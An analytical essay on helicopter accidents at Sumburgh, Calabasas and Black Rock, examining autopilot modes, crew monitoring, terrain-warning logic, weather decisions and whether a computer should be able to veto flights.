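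A computer can compare speed with a target, sink rate with a maximum and height with the chart many times a second, and can detect when the power is too low for the speed. CHC already ran 127 automatic checks on its Super Pumas' data after each flight, but its low-speed check worked only above 600 feet, to avoid false alarms from crews slowing down to land. G-WNSB was already under 460 feet when it dropped below 60 knots, the speed that triggered the check. If the commander had recovered, the steep nose-up angle would have shown up in the data, but the low-speed check would have missed the flight.

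### What the limits leave out

If G-WNSB had flown down the charted path at exactly 80 knots, it would have met every limit and still been in cloud at 300 feet. The crew needed other information to decide whether to attempt the landing and what to do if it failed.

Attempting the approach was reasonable, because visibility was 2,800 metres and the approach required 1,000. But the crew had not obtained the latest weather for Scatsta, their planned alternative, also on Shetland. By 17:20 the cloud there was solid at 300 feet, and the lowest minimum for an approach was 550 feet. At Kirkwall, in Orkney, cloud was down to 100 feet. Wick, on the mainland, was almost clear. The helicopter had about 900 kilograms of fuel, and a flight there would use 480.

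The commander repeatedly suggested that they would be able to land, and the co-pilot agreed. The AAIB thought this expectation might have come from long experience, because the commander had always seen the airport in good time on earlier approaches to Sumburgh. Two days before the accident, another CHC crew had flown the same approach with all four axes engaged and the autopilot set to level off at 350 feet. They went around at that height and returned to Aberdeen.

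A computer could do some of the arithmetic in comparing Scatsta with Wick, using the latest weather reports and the fuel reading. But an autopilot that checks only airspeed, sink rate and deviation from the path uses none of this information, so it will fly just as steadily on an approach that has no chance of success.

A crew flying into Stavanger, Norway, on 25 September 2020 had to make a different judgement about where to land. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Serious aviation incident during approach to Stavanger Airport Sola* (2023) does not mention the autopilot of their S-92, LN-ONQ. The emergency began in the gearbox, so the flight is not evidence for or against automation. At 14:11, as the helicopter descended through 4,500 feet, a caution light warned of low oil pressure. A metal washer, which had probably fallen in during maintenance, was blocking more than half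 of an oil passage.

The instruments showed that pressure had fallen to 28 psi and the oil had reached 214°C. Below 5 psi, with the other gearbox warnings showing, the checklist would have required an immediate landing, even on the sea. At a higher pressure, the pilots had to weigh a possible gearbox failure against the danger of capsizing after landing on water. They could have saved a few minutes by landing on the nearest stretch of coast, but there would have been no fire crew, and they would have had to bring an idling engine back up to power, which would have put more load on the gearbox. They flew on to the airport at 200 feet and landed at 14:27. NSIA considered this good judgement, although it had not calculated how much longer the gearbox would have lasted.

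### How well pilots watch an autopilot

LN-OIJ's crew had three to six seconds to recognise their problem. On G-WNSB, the co-pilot gave his warning more than 20 seconds after the speed fell below 70 knots, the minimum for instrument flight in the mode the pilots were using. A slow loss of speed gives a crew more time but is easy to miss, because little changes from one moment to the next.

One of the AAIB's two specialists estimated that the lapse of attention lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Neither could establish the reason, because the pilots remembered too little. The co-pilot had noticed the commander looking up at some point, perhaps for the runway. Meanwhile, the co-pilot had to read heights off a chart, answer the control tower and look outside. The co-pilot tended to defer to the commander, who had 1,894 hours on the type to the co-pilot's 427. The co-pilot did not recall any training in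 how to monitor another pilot on an approach.

The same two pilots had caught a speed error earlier that afternoon. The co-pilot was flying towards an oil platform that was in sight, so neither of them had to search for the landing place. When the speed dropped to about 70 knots, the commander mentioned it and the co-pilot added power. The speed fell to 62 knots before it recovered.

The AAIB lists other crews who missed a falling airspeed. In 2004 an S-61 approaching Den Helder in the Netherlands slowed from 70 to 20 knots in about 20 seconds in cloud and touched the water before the captain could stop the descent. The crew of the Turkish Airlines Boeing at Amsterdam in 2009 did not react when the frame of the airspeed display changed colour and flashed. These cases show that the error is not limited to one crew or one kind of cockpit, but we cannot tell from a list of accidents how often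 monitoring fails, because successes leave fewer records. The AAIB does describe one success, in which the pilot of an AW189 noticed the helicopter following an odd path during a search pattern, switched off the autopilot's path-following modes and returned to stable flight.

According to CHC's flight data, its Super Pumas made 2,611 three-axis approaches to airports in 2013. On 53 of them, or 2 percent, the speed fell below 70 knots between 1,000 and 400 feet, and on two it fell to 50 knots or less. Crews seldom let the speed fall far in cloud. Only five of the 53 approaches took place with cloud reported below 1,000 feet, and none of those five went below 65 knots. The data do not show which pilots slowed down on purpose, and the AAIB published no matching count for four-axis approaches, so these figures cannot show how much the fourth axis helps.

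The AAIB recommended that European regulators require regular training in how to scan the instruments of each type of aircraft. Neither pilot of G-WNSB had received such training for the Super Puma's screens. It may shorten lapses in monitoring, but the pilot flying still has to check the speed every few seconds while controlling it by hand.

### Low-speed protection and the fourth axis

On the EC225, a later Super Puma, the autopilot takes over the collective if the speed drops below 65 knots in the mode that G-WNSB's commander was using. With this feature, G-WNSB's autopilot would have taken over the collective at about 450 feet, nearly half a minute before impact and well before the speed became critical.

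Alarms would have come later. G-WNSB had no terrain warning system, so the manufacturer Honeywell ran the accident data through one in a laboratory. It produced a "sink rate" alert at 179 feet, 5.7 seconds before impact. Researchers working with Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then tried an alert for unusual combinations of torque and airspeed. Even at the more sensitive of two settings, it came 11.5 seconds before impact, about a second before the co-pilot's own warning. An alarm set to go off earlier would sound on more normal flights, which does more harm than a little unneeded power from the autopilot.

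The advice to use all four axes predated the accident. After an EC225 hit the sea near a North Sea platform in 2009, the AAIB recommended that operators make the best use of their autopilots, and the CAA issued a notice in October 2011. CHC's figures for 2013 show that this general advice had little effect on its pilots' habits.

In 2014 CHC replaced the advice with a rule. Its Super Puma crews had to fly every instrument approach with the autopilot on four axes, at a fixed speed agreed beforehand. If the autopilot could not use the collective, pitch had to control airspeed instead of the rate of descent. Too little power would then make the helicopter sink faster without slowing it down. The crew might reach the minimum height too soon, but they would be flying at 80 knots and could climb away.

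Flying the approach on four axes would not necessarily have saved G-WNSB. The autopilot would have held 80 knots, but it would also have kept descending through 300 feet at the selected rate unless someone had set a height for it to level off at, which the commander had not done. With a height set, it could have levelled off without losing speed, as it did for the crew on 21 August. On three axes, levelling off automatically would have made the loss of speed worse, as the AAIB points out, because the autopilot would have raised the nose without adding power.

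Whether a helicopter has terrain warnings can also depend on regulation. European rules require terrain warning systems on larger offshore helicopters whose individual airworthiness certificates were first issued after 2018. Canada had no such rule when its Transportation Safety Board (TSB) reported on a 2019 S-92 occurrence. According to the TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation report A19A0055*, manufacturers and operators could therefore disable some of the system's warnings, and this had happened on the S-92.

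### Automatic go-arounds and the 50-knot limit

An automatic go-around helps a crew who have just looked up from the instruments and seen only cloud. The crew must still decide when to start it, so it can't help them if they haven't realised that they need to abandon the approach.

An autopilot may also need more speed than the helicopter has. The S-92 autopilot's ordinary path-following modes require at least 50 knots. G-WNSB had slowed to 40 knots at the minimum height, where its crew should have been levelling off.

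TSB's *Inadvertent Descent During Departure* describes an S-92 whose crew engaged the go-around mode while departing over the sea east of Newfoundland on 23 July 2011. The helicopter reached 67 knots, but its nose rose past 9 degrees and it began to slow. At 56 knots the captain briefly pressed the button that releases the stick's trim and pulled the stick back abruptly. Letting go of the button reset the autopilot's target speed to 54 knots. Seconds later the speed fell below the 50-knot limit and the autopilot stopped controlling the flight path, leaving the pilots to control a helicopter that was already slowing.

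Every takeoff from a rig begins below that speed. On 24 February 2020 the S-92 LN-ONT left the Maersk Invincible rig in the North Sea with 11 people aboard, at night and in heavy rain. The lit rig was behind the pilots, and they could see no horizon ahead. *Night Offshore Take-Off Loss of Control Incident*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance that quotes the official report at length, describes what happened next. The co-pilot, flying by hand, lowered the nose by five degrees to accelerate, and the airspeed reached 28 knots. Then the nose rose at 6.4 degrees per second to more than 25 degrees, and the airspeed fell to zero.

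The helicopter flew backwards for about 210 metres, at up to 49 knots. Both pilots were disoriented, and for a time the co-pilot was unsure who had control. The commander recovered only after seeing the rig go past on the right, and took control 34 seconds after the forward acceleration began. The terrain warning sounded 15 seconds later, when the recovery was already under way. The helicopter came within 175 feet of the sea.

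Bristow, the operator, required the pilot monitoring to take control if the pilot flying did not respond to two challenges. The rule only helps if one of the two pilots still knows what the aircraft is doing.

Sikorsky's Rig Approach upgrade, first certified in 2013, lets crews engage the autopilot below 50 knots. According to the abstract of NSIA's *Final Report S92 (LN-ONT), vicinity Maersk Invincible Platform North Sea* (2024) on the safety website SKYbrary, offshore helicopters "could usefully be equipped with low speed flight modes". NSIA did not make this a recommendation. Aerossurance reports that it considered doing so, but the organisations it consulted disagreed about the benefit of an extensive and expensive upgrade.

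NSIA's *Report on serious aviation incident on 24 February 2020* (2024) makes two formal recommendations, both about crew procedures. The Norwegian regulator should check how crews identify threats before a flight, and Bristow should introduce a standard call for abnormal pitch angles on passenger flights. NSIA published the report on 15 February 2024, 13 days before LN-OIJ's nose rose too far. A pitch call is easy to introduce, but on LN-ONT the person who would have made it was disoriented too, so a low-speed autopilot mode addresses the problem more directly.

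### Does more autopilot make worse pilots?

The objection to a rule like CHC's is that pilots who always have the autopilot control all four axes get less practice at flying by hand on instruments, which they must still do when the autopilot disconnects or the speed is too low for it. The worry is reasonable because those moments tend to be difficult, and the helicopter may be close to the sea, in the dark or already off its path.

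Neither G-WNSB nor LN-ONT is good evidence that this had happened. G-WNSB's commander had more than 10,500 flying hours and had set the power by hand on 16 of 20 recent approaches to Sumburgh. The commander was well practised with the collective but did not look at the airspeed for half a minute. LN-ONT's co-pilot had 5,800 hours and had made 11 night landings on offshore decks in the previous 90 days. NSIA attributes the co-pilot's overcorrection to disorientation and adds that holding down the trim release button may have made it worse. Bristow had no standard procedure for using that button at the time.

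These crews were in practice, so their accidents cannot show what happens to pilots who are out of practice. Because of its rule, CHC could run a fairer test by comparing its pilots' hand-flown approaches in the simulator before and after 2014. Its twice-yearly checks already included non-precision approaches flown both with and without the autopilot's path-following modes.

The evidence from Sumburgh favours using the autopilot on all four axes when carrying passengers in cloud, and practising hand-flying at other times. Landings in clear weather maintain a pilot's handling skills but give no practice in flying on instruments alone. Pilots can practise that in a simulator, although it cannot fully reproduce the sensations of acceleration that mislead them in the dark.

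## Calabasas, 2020: the decision to continue into cloud

On 26 January 2020, a Sikorsky S-76B crashed near Calabasas, California, killing all nine people aboard. Its pilot was allowed to fly only in visual conditions, unlike the Super Puma crew at Sumburgh, who had permission to descend through cloud. The helicopter, N72EX, was taking the retired basketball player Kobe Bryant, his daughter and six other passengers from Santa Ana to Camarillo. It climbed into low cloud above a highway, entered a tightening left turn and hit a hillside.

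*Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, concludes that the pilot decided to continue into cloud, became disoriented there and lost control. The helicopter, N72EX, had an autopilot that could very probably have kept it upright. It is much harder to say whether any machine could have prevented the decision to fly into that weather.

### A marginal forecast

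Island Express Helicopters, the operator, was approved only for visual flight, although N72EX was equipped and certified to fly on instruments with one pilot. US rules required the pilot to see at least half a statute mile by day, stay at least 300 feet above the ground, keep clear of cloud and have the surface in sight. The company asked for visibility of one nautical mile (1.15 statute miles) and recommended flying 500 to 1,000 feet above the ground.

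Early that morning, forecasts for the four airports along the route gave visibilities of 4 to 6 miles and cloud at 1,000 to 1,700 feet above the ground. The weather turned out worse, and at 07:51 Van Nuys, north-west of Los Angeles, reported visibility of 2.5 miles. At 08:58 a new forecast for Van Nuys gave 2 miles until 09:30 and 4 miles afterwards.

The investigators could not establish which of these reports the pilot had read. Before leaving, the pilot showed the charter broker a colour-coded weather map on a phone and described a route north and east around the worst of the cloud.

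According to AVweb's *NTSB*, an account of the board's public hearing, investigators found nothing in the current or forecast weather to suggest that the pilot should have cancelled the flight. The National Weather Service had issued one broad warning, a 06:45 advisory for mist, fog and cloud-covered mountains over an area that included Calabasas.

### The chances to stop

The flight lasted less than 40 minutes. The options in the table are ones that the pilot's training, or the airports nearby, made available.

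| Local time | Situation | What the pilot could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 09:07 | N72EX leaves Santa Ana with cloud at 1,000 feet and 4 miles' visibility | Wait for the cloud to lift |
| 09:21 to 09:32 | It circles near Burbank at 40 to 70 knots while controllers deal with other traffic | Turn back, or ask to land at Burbank |
| about 09:35 | It passes a mile from the centre of Burbank airport, in 2.5 miles' visibility | Land at Burbank or Van Nuys |
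| 09:42:45 | It joins Highway 101 at 140 knots (260 km/h), 550 feet above the ground | Slow down, or return to Van Nuys |
| 09:44:21 | Rising ground leaves it only 300 feet up | Slow down and turn round, or land |
| 09:44:34 | It is entering cloud and starts to climb | Level the helicopter, hold the heading and engage the autopilot |

The pilot's best chance to land was probably at Burbank, where he had already slowed down, was next to an airport and had just heard the weather from the controller. The passengers would then have had to continue by car. At a meeting in May 2019, which the pilot of N72EX attended, Island Express's director of operations told pilots to land and call a taxi if the weather required it. The company recorded 150 weather cancellations that year and flew about 495 charter flights.

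West of Van Nuys, speed began to take away the remaining choices. From videos taken at nearby baseball fields, the NTSB estimated a visibility of 1 to 1.5 miles under the cloud. At 140 knots a helicopter covers a mile in 22 seconds. Turning back also takes room. In a level turn the sideways part of the rotor's thrust supplies the acceleration v²/r, so the radius is

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the speed and φ the bank angle. With 20 degrees of bank in still air, the radius is about 1,450 metres at 140 knots and 270 metres at 60. Before it is pointing back the way it came, the helicopter moves forward by one radius. At 140 knots, that uses up nine-tenths of a mile.

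The pilot had been trained to slow down before reaching bad weather, and a colleague gave 60 to 100 knots as the usual range. N72EX was still flying at about 140 knots when it reached the cloud.

### Forty seconds of climbing

At 09:44:34 the pilot told a controller that the helicopter was climbing above the cloud layers. Burbank had reported the cloud tops at 2,400 feet above sea level. N72EX was at 1,370 feet and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, so the pilot could expect to be above the clouds in about 40 seconds.

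The helicopter also began a gentle left turn. Investigators thought the pilot probably started this turn deliberately to follow the highway, according to Plane & Pilot's *Breaking News* (2021). In cloud, a steady turn comes to feel like straight and level flight, because the inner ear detects the start of a roll but stops sensing the turn after about 30 seconds at a constant bank and rate of turn. Pilots call this illusion "the leans".

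The pilot's weight gives little help. In a balanced turn the occupants feel pressed straight down into their seats, with a force of

n = 1 / cos φ

times their normal weight. At 20 degrees of bank that is 1.06, an increase of 6 percent, which is easy to miss.

The pilot could detect the bank only from the instruments, but was also dealing with requests from the controller, who had not been following the flight. The controller asked where the helicopter was, then asked the pilot to press a button that would highlight it on radar. To reach the button, the pilot had to look towards the centre panel and take a hand off the collective. Moving the head while turning can make the illusions worse.

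At 09:45:10, 36 seconds after the turn began, the helicopter banked more steeply and left the line of the road. It peaked at 2,370 feet, which was within 30 feet of the reported cloud tops, according to Informa Markets' *Examining why the Island Express S-76 carrying Kobe Bryant crashed*. Two seconds later the pilot told the controller that the helicopter was climbing to 4,000 feet, but it was already descending. Over the next 19 seconds it lost height at an average of nearly 4,000 feet per minute.

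A second illusion can explain that last message. The inner ear, like an accelerometer, responds the same way to acceleration and tilt. The pilot of a helicopter that gains 3 knots every second feels as though the nose were 9 degrees higher than it is, by the same formula as for a tilted rotor, a = g tan θ. A pilot who trusts that feeling may push the nose down, which adds speed and strengthens the illusion.

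No recorder captured what happened in the cockpit. Island Express had removed the voice recorder while refitting the cabin, as the rules allowed, so investigators relied on position broadcasts, radio messages and cameras on the ground. They could not tell where the pilot was looking. The case for disorientation is still strong, because the pilot reported that he was climbing while the helicopter was descending steeply, and investigators found no sign of another cause in the wreckage or the medical tests.

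### What the autopilot could have done

N72EX had a four-axis Honeywell autopilot. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the board's report that the autopilot could climb to a preset altitude and level off. Sumwalt thought that if the pilot had engaged it, the helicopter would probably have climbed safely through the cloud.

That judgement is convincing, because the autopilot uses gyros to sense vertical, and gyros are not subject to the leans. The cloud was also thin enough to climb through in less than a minute. But the choice of mode would have mattered. Attitude hold could have preserved the left bank, if that was the angle the pilot had set, whereas a heading mode would have rolled the helicopter level.

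The pilot was almost certainly flying by hand. The board's formal findings do not mention whether the autopilot was on, but Sumwalt assumed in his statement that it was off, and Plane & Pilot reports the same from the hearing. The flight path also suggests this, since a working autopilot set to hold a heading and a rate of climb does not enter a tightening, descending turn. The system may still have been damping the helicopter's rotation.

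Lack of instruction does not explain this. An outside instructor had taught the company's pilots to level the helicopter by hand, climb at 75 to 80 knots, engage the autopilot's heading, airspeed and vertical speed modes, and only then call a controller. The pilot had passed a check that included the autopilot and recovery from cloud seven months earlier. But only about 75 of the pilot's 8,577 flying hours were on instruments. At least 68 of those were simulated, typically with a device that blocks the view outside, which leaves at most seven hours in real cloud.

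A pilot who expects to be out of cloud in 40 seconds may see no need for the autopilot, and one who feels level has no reason to use it. USHST therefore preferred equipment that works without action by the pilot. Its analysts sorted 104 fatal US helicopter accidents from 2009 to 2013 into 18 categories. Loss of control, unintended flight into cloud and low-altitude collisions accounted for half of the accidents and 104 deaths, compared with 96 deaths in all the other categories combined. Many of the loss-of-control accidents that followed disorientation began like N72EX's, with a climbing turn and falling airspeed.

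These figures show how often such accidents happen, but not how many an autopilot would prevent. Sumwalt also cited a board review of 60 air ambulance crashes, which found that a second pilot, an autopilot or both might have prevented most of them. The review does not separate the effect of an autopilot from that of a second pilot, and the helicopter at Calabasas crashed with an autopilot on board.

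A terrain warning system, which N72EX did not have, would probably have helped less. Bill English, who led the investigation, told the board that with hills all around, the system's alerts would have been "a confusing factor" for a disoriented pilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

### What a machine would need to know to refuse the weather

Even a perfect autopilot would have left N72EX above a layer of cloud, operated by a company without approval for instrument flight. To keep the helicopter out of the cloud, a machine would have had to compare the weather with the route, and the weather reports had a gap where they were most needed.

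Airports report cloud height above their own ground. Converted to height above sea level, the last reports before N72EX reached the highway put the cloud at about 1,900 feet at Van Nuys, to the east, and 1,680 feet at Camarillo, to the west. A few seconds before entering cloud, the helicopter crossed ground about 1,075 feet above sea level. A computer relying on the two airports' reports would have predicted a gap of 600 to 830 feet between the ground and the cloud, enough to meet both the legal minimum and the company's recommendation. The actual cloud base was at 1,300 to 1,400 feet, and possibly lower in places, which left only 225 to 325 feet.

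People who knew the area could have predicted this. A local forecaster told the investigators that cool air collects in a low part of the hills there, and that when the cloud at Van Nuys is at 1,000 feet or lower, visibility along the highway is often worse than elsewhere. A private pilot who lived nearby described fog from the coast building up against the same hills.

That knowledge is hard to turn into a rule for a computer. Van Nuys was reporting cloud at 1,100 feet, just above the forecaster's threshold. The latest forecast gave 1,000 feet, but only until 09:30, and N72EX reached the hills at 09:44. A rule using either the Van Nuys report or the forecast for the time of arrival would have missed the danger by 100 or 200 feet. A rule with a wider margin would have caught it, but would also have refused more flights on mornings when the highway was clear.

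Extra observations would help more than a better rule. A networked weather camera stood 1.9 miles east of the crash site, at 1,320 feet, and a city camera beside the highway filmed N72EX as it flew towards the cloud. Software that recognised cloud-covered hills in such pictures might have warned the pilot at Burbank, ten minutes before the crash. It would still need to detect when an image was out of date or showed the wrong valley.

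Some of the other inputs are much harder to obtain than others. Terrain comes from a stored map. Fuel and flying time can be calculated, as in the choice between Scatsta and Wick. Alternative airports are a little harder to assess, because each must be open and have good enough weather, but N72EX had two suitable ones within minutes.

A computer could also check whether the pilot was keeping those alternatives open. Suppose a company requires its pilots to be able to turn round within half the distance they can see. The highest permitted speed is then

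v = √(½ g D tan φ)

where D is the visibility. With 20 degrees of bank, this gives 165 knots in Burbank's 2.5 miles and 104 knots in a visibility of 1 mile. N72EX would have been within the limit at Burbank and 36 knots above it near Calabasas. Such a warning does not require a judgement about the whole trip, but it does require a measurement of the visibility ahead, which position and airspeed sensors cannot provide.

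The decision to fly also depends on the value of the trip, which no sensor measures. Bryant was flying to a basketball tournament, and arriving late would have done little harm. When an injured person is waiting for an air ambulance, a pilot's refusal to fly may be fatal.

### What already limits the choice

Fixed weather minima are the simplest constraint. Everyone can know them in advance, and passengers cannot negotiate them. But a pilot can meet them without knowing what the weather is ten miles ahead. N72EX may have met the legal minima for height and visibility until seconds before it entered cloud.

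Risk-scoring forms are meant to account for more of the situation. Island Express's form added points for each hazard and required the director of operations' involvement at 45. The pilot completed it at 06:57, with a total of 12. By departure, visibility below 3 miles would have added nine points, and the special clearance needed to cross controlled airspace in poor visibility another eight, for a total of 29. The poor visibility would also have required a call to the director, for which the form subtracted eight points, reducing the total to 21.

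A score of 21 or 29 still counted as low risk. Adding points works badly when the danger comes from a combination of conditions, such as low cloud and high ground, that are each manageable alone. The threshold of 45 also seems to have been too high to be of much use. Investigators reviewed the company's forms from November 2019 to January 2020 and found none that reached it.

Two of the form's fixed requirements might have helped more than its total. The special clearance would have required the pilot to call the director and write down an alternative plan. The company had no written rule on when pilots should update a form, and the pilot of N72EX did not update his. The NTSB doubted that a call would have led to a cancellation, because the director had looked at the weather that morning and thought the flight could go ahead with a delay of an hour at most. But it thought that a plan for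 landing elsewhere might have made it easier for the pilot to stop.

US air ambulances work under stricter rules, set out in the Federal Register's *Helicopter Air Ambulance, Commercial Helicopter, and Part 91 Helicopter Operations* (2014). They have their own weather minima, and the larger operators must run control centres, whose staff follow flights and pass on weather information. A risk analysis is compulsory before each flight. It covers obstacles, terrain, fuel, the landing site, the weather, and the crew's fatigue and "life events" (FAA, 2025). The FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* explains that this is needed because the call may come at two in the morning, for a landing place the pilot has never seen.

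Many air ambulance operators also withhold the patient's condition from the pilot until the pilot has accepted or refused the flight. A pilot who knows that a child is dying may see the same cloud as less of an obstacle. Withholding this information is easy and removes a source of pressure, but it works only before takeoff, because the pilot can usually guess the patient's condition once the patient is on board. Charter operators have no equivalent information to withhold from a pilot flying a regular client.

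### Should a machine have a veto?

The argument for a veto starts from the pressure on the pilot of N72EX. The NTSB found no sign that the company, the broker or Bryant had pushed for the flight, and concluded that the pressure was probably self-induced. Bryant almost always asked for this pilot and trusted the pilot to fly his children without him, and the two had become something like friends. The destination was only about 25 miles away, less than ten minutes' flying. People tend to stick to a plan as conditions change, especially as they get closer to the goal. Investigators call this plan continuation bias.

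The evidence for these motives is circumstantial. The pilot left no account of the decision, and most colleagues described someone cautious. One had heard that the pilot took chances, and remembered the pilot's story of descending through cloud over the sea when low on fuel, but did not know if it was true. A computer veto would work the same way whichever explanation was right. Friendship with the client would not affect it, and its limit would be the same ten minutes from the destination as at the start.

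However, commercial pressure could still influence the people who set the limit. Island Express chose the points and the threshold on its own form, and in three months no flight reached the threshold. A company that loses money on every refused flight has a reason to set a machine's limit just as leniently. A veto would therefore need a limit approved by the regulator and a record of every change to it.

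Testing such a system would also be difficult because crashes are rare. If a system accepts N flights and none of them crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 flights without a crash, which would take Island Express about 600 years at 495 flights a year.

Developers could get answers sooner by counting warning signs, such as flights that went below 300 feet or stayed at cruising speed in poor visibility. The NTSB recommended that the company record and review flight data to find such habits. Pilots who fly alone, as Island Express's did, have few colleagues to notice these habits. Developers could also use the records to check whether a veto reduced risky flying. The records would be less useful for judging flights the system refused, because nobody would know how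 those flights would have ended.

Such a system could wrongly refuse many flights. If, for example, one flight in 10,000 in marginal weather would end in a crash, and the system caught 90 percent of those but also refused 5 percent of the safe ones, it would stop more than 550 safe flights for every crash it prevented. That may be justified to save nine lives when charter passengers can go by car, but some refusals of air ambulance flights could lead to a patient's death.

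Rescues can justify more risk, though it is easy to overstate how much. Suppose a flight raises a patient's chance of survival by s, and carries a crew of n who would all die in a crash. Counting only lives, the flight is worthwhile if the probability of a crash, p, satisfies

p < s / n

If the flight adds 5 percentage points to the patient's chances and has a crew of four, the limit is one crash in 80 flights. No operator could work at that rate, since a crew that made 100 such flights would have about a 70 percent chance of crashing. A rescue service therefore needs a much lower limit, which it can set in advance for each kind of flight. A machine could estimate the risk and let people decide how much is acceptable. Air ambulance operators already do something close to this when they keep the patient's condition from the pilot.

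Another objection is legal. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Island Express's manual likewise left the pilot to decide whether a flight could start, continue or end safely. If a machine shared that authority, pilots might take the absence of a warning as approval and watch the weather less carefully.

This objection is weak before takeoff, because companies already refuse flights that their pilots would accept. Island Express's form required management's agreement for any flight that scored 45 or more. A system that can only block flights does not force a pilot to fly. Sumwalt suggested a second pilot as a human version of this check, since one might have questioned the decision to enter the cloud. The oil company Chevron required two pilots when it chartered N72EX. Two pilots can share a mistaken expectation,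 as they did at Sumburgh, but unlike a system that relies on airport reports, a second pilot can also act on what is visible through the windscreen.

The objection is much stronger in flight, because a system that stops a helicopter from continuing must also send it somewhere else. At Burbank, the system could have proposed landing at the adjacent airport. Nine minutes later, above a highway in the hills with a mile's visibility, it would have had to choose between turning towards ground that was not visible and landing among roads, slopes and wires. The pilot would need the power to overrule that choice, so the system's veto would by then be only advice.

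## Rescue 116, 2017: low flight on autopilot towards an island missing from the database

An autopilot would probably have carried N72EX safely up through the cloud at Calabasas, but it can also fly a helicopter into the ground. In the early hours of 14 March 2017, a Sikorsky S-92A working for the Irish Coast Guard hit Black Rock, an island off County Mayo, killing all four people aboard. The helicopter, registered EI-ICR and flying as Rescue 116, had its autopilot engaged and working. It was holding 200 feet above the sea, and charts of the time gave the height of Black Rock as 282 feet.

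The stored map in the helicopter's terrain warning system did not include the island. According to the final report by Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021), the crew also had a weather radar, a moving map, a printed route guide and an infrared camera. The route guide listed the island, but the pilots never mentioned its height. The crew member at the camera's screen gave the first clear warning 12 seconds before impact.

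### Down to 200 feet

Rescue 116 left Dublin at 23:02 to support another rescue helicopter, which was flying to a fishing boat 140 nautical miles (260 km) off the coast to collect an injured man. He had lost a piece of his thumb, according to AIN's *Bad Night At Black Rock* (2022). The crew first planned to refuel at Sligo, but the commander calculated that refuelling at Blacksod, a lighthouse with a helipad on the Mayo coast, would save 700 pounds of fuel and half an hour.

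The cloud at Blacksod was at 300 to 500 feet. To get beneath it, the commander chose a stored route whose first waypoint, BLKMO, was in the water just off the eastern end of Black Rock. The crew would fly out past the waypoint, descend over the sea and follow the route back in. Neither pilot had been to Blacksod recently. The commander thought it had been about 15 years.

The helicopter passed the waypoint westbound, still well above the rock, as one of the S-92's automatic rescue modes flew the descent. It levelled off at 200 feet and turned left, back towards BLKMO. The co-pilot set the speed to 75 knots, and the wind was now behind them.

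### Three errors of zero

For the last part of the flight, the autopilot was controlling airspeed, height by radar altimeter, and position along the route. For each it compared a measurement with a target:

speed error = 75 knots − airspeed

height error = 200 feet − radar height

track error = sideways distance from the line to BLKMO

If all three are zero, the autopilot has nothing to correct. None of them depends on what lies ahead. As with a cliff, the radar height stays at 200 feet almost until the helicopter reaches the rock.

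From the west, the line to BLKMO crossed Black Rock, so the autopilot made a collision more likely by following it accurately. A helicopter using an older navigation system with an error of several hundred metres might have missed the rock.

CHC Ireland, the operator, could not say for certain why the route began there. Its staff suggested that the designer had wanted crews to know where the rock was, or that older equipment had needed resetting over a known landmark. In either case, starting at the rock would have made sense if pilots flew there at a safe height and looked at it, but the route guide gave no minimum height for any part of the route.

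When a new wind turbine appeared near one of the Dublin routes in 2014, some CHC pilots were reluctant to store its position in the navigation computer in case somebody selected it as a waypoint and flew towards it.

### What the maps and the radar showed

The route guide contained the best information. Its table of obstacles listed Black Rock Lighthouse at 310 feet, which included the 10 percent CHC added to charted heights. The accompanying chart was harder to read because the cross marking the waypoint covered part of the small red dot for the lighthouse, and the numbered obstacle symbol was more than half a mile to the west. A note at the front called the guide "a work in progress".

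The commander read the waypoint's name aloud as "Black Rock" and later read out a warning about turbulence from the route's notes. The co-pilot then asked for time to study the map. Neither pilot mentioned the height of the rock. The commander had complained about the cockpit lighting, which may have made small print harder to read.

Six days earlier, another crew had planned to use the same route at 500 feet or more. One of them had worked at Sligo and remembered a large rock there, so they checked the table and raised the planned height to 900 feet. One of the men aboard Rescue 116 had also been on that flight, but a colleague doubted that the conversation about the rock had made much impression on him. Crews could evidently use the guide to confirm a danger they already suspected, but it was much less reliable for alerting them to one they didn't know about.

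When investigators flew the route in another of CHC's helicopters, its moving map ended east of Black Rock and showed the waypoint BLKMO on a blank white margin. A laptop in the cabin showed plain blue sea at the island's position. Ireland's mapping agency had supplied the laptop's map for finding places inland, and its detail stopped about 4 kilometres short of the rock. CHC had no formal process for approving the maps on either device.

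The weather radar was the only source the pilots were using to look ahead that could have detected the rock without a map. The co-pilot had set it to a range of 10 miles, so a rock 1.3 miles away would have appeared in the bottom eighth of the picture. At the commander's request, he had also chosen a high-sensitivity ground-mapping mode that does not filter out echoes from waves. The radar had another mode designed for small targets at short range. Twice during the descent and the turn, the co-pilot reported that the way ahead was clear on both the radar and the terrain warning display.

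The terrain display could not show Black Rock at any range, so its agreement with the radar was no further evidence that the path was clear. The manuals warned against relying on either display to detect obstacles, navigating primarily by the moving map, or using the camera to navigate or manoeuvre. At 200 feet on a dark night, the crew could therefore rely only on the printed guide and whatever they could see through the windscreen.

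### How a terrain warning system computes an alert

EI-ICR had a Honeywell Mark XXII, which combined satellite position, air pressure and radar height to estimate the helicopter's position and its height above sea level. It compared these with stored maps of terrain and obstacles. In simplified form, the computer checks each point along the track ahead and gives an alert if

z(s) + m > h + s w / v

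where s is the distance to the point, z(s) the stored height there, and m the required clearance. The helicopter's height is h, its rate of climb w and its speed over the ground v. In level flight w is zero, so a helicopter at 200 feet should get an alert for a 282-foot rock whatever the clearance m. If the map has sea at that point, z is zero, and there is no alert unless m is more than 200 feet.

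At 120 knots, the Mark XXII computer normally checked only 1.1 nautical miles ahead, which gave 33 seconds' warning. A switch for low flying cut this to 0.75 nautical miles, or about 22 seconds. Below 100 knots the distance shrank further, and at 70 knots or less the computer stopped checking ahead.

Rescue 116's crew had selected the low-altitude setting from their checklist and were flying at 77 knots. If the warning distance shrinks evenly from 0.75 miles at 100 knots to nothing at 70, it would be about 320 metres at 77 knots, which the helicopter covered in six or seven seconds. Even with Black Rock in the database, the alarm might have sounded later than the crew member's warning. The terrain display could have helped much more, because the co-pilot was checking it several minutes before impact.

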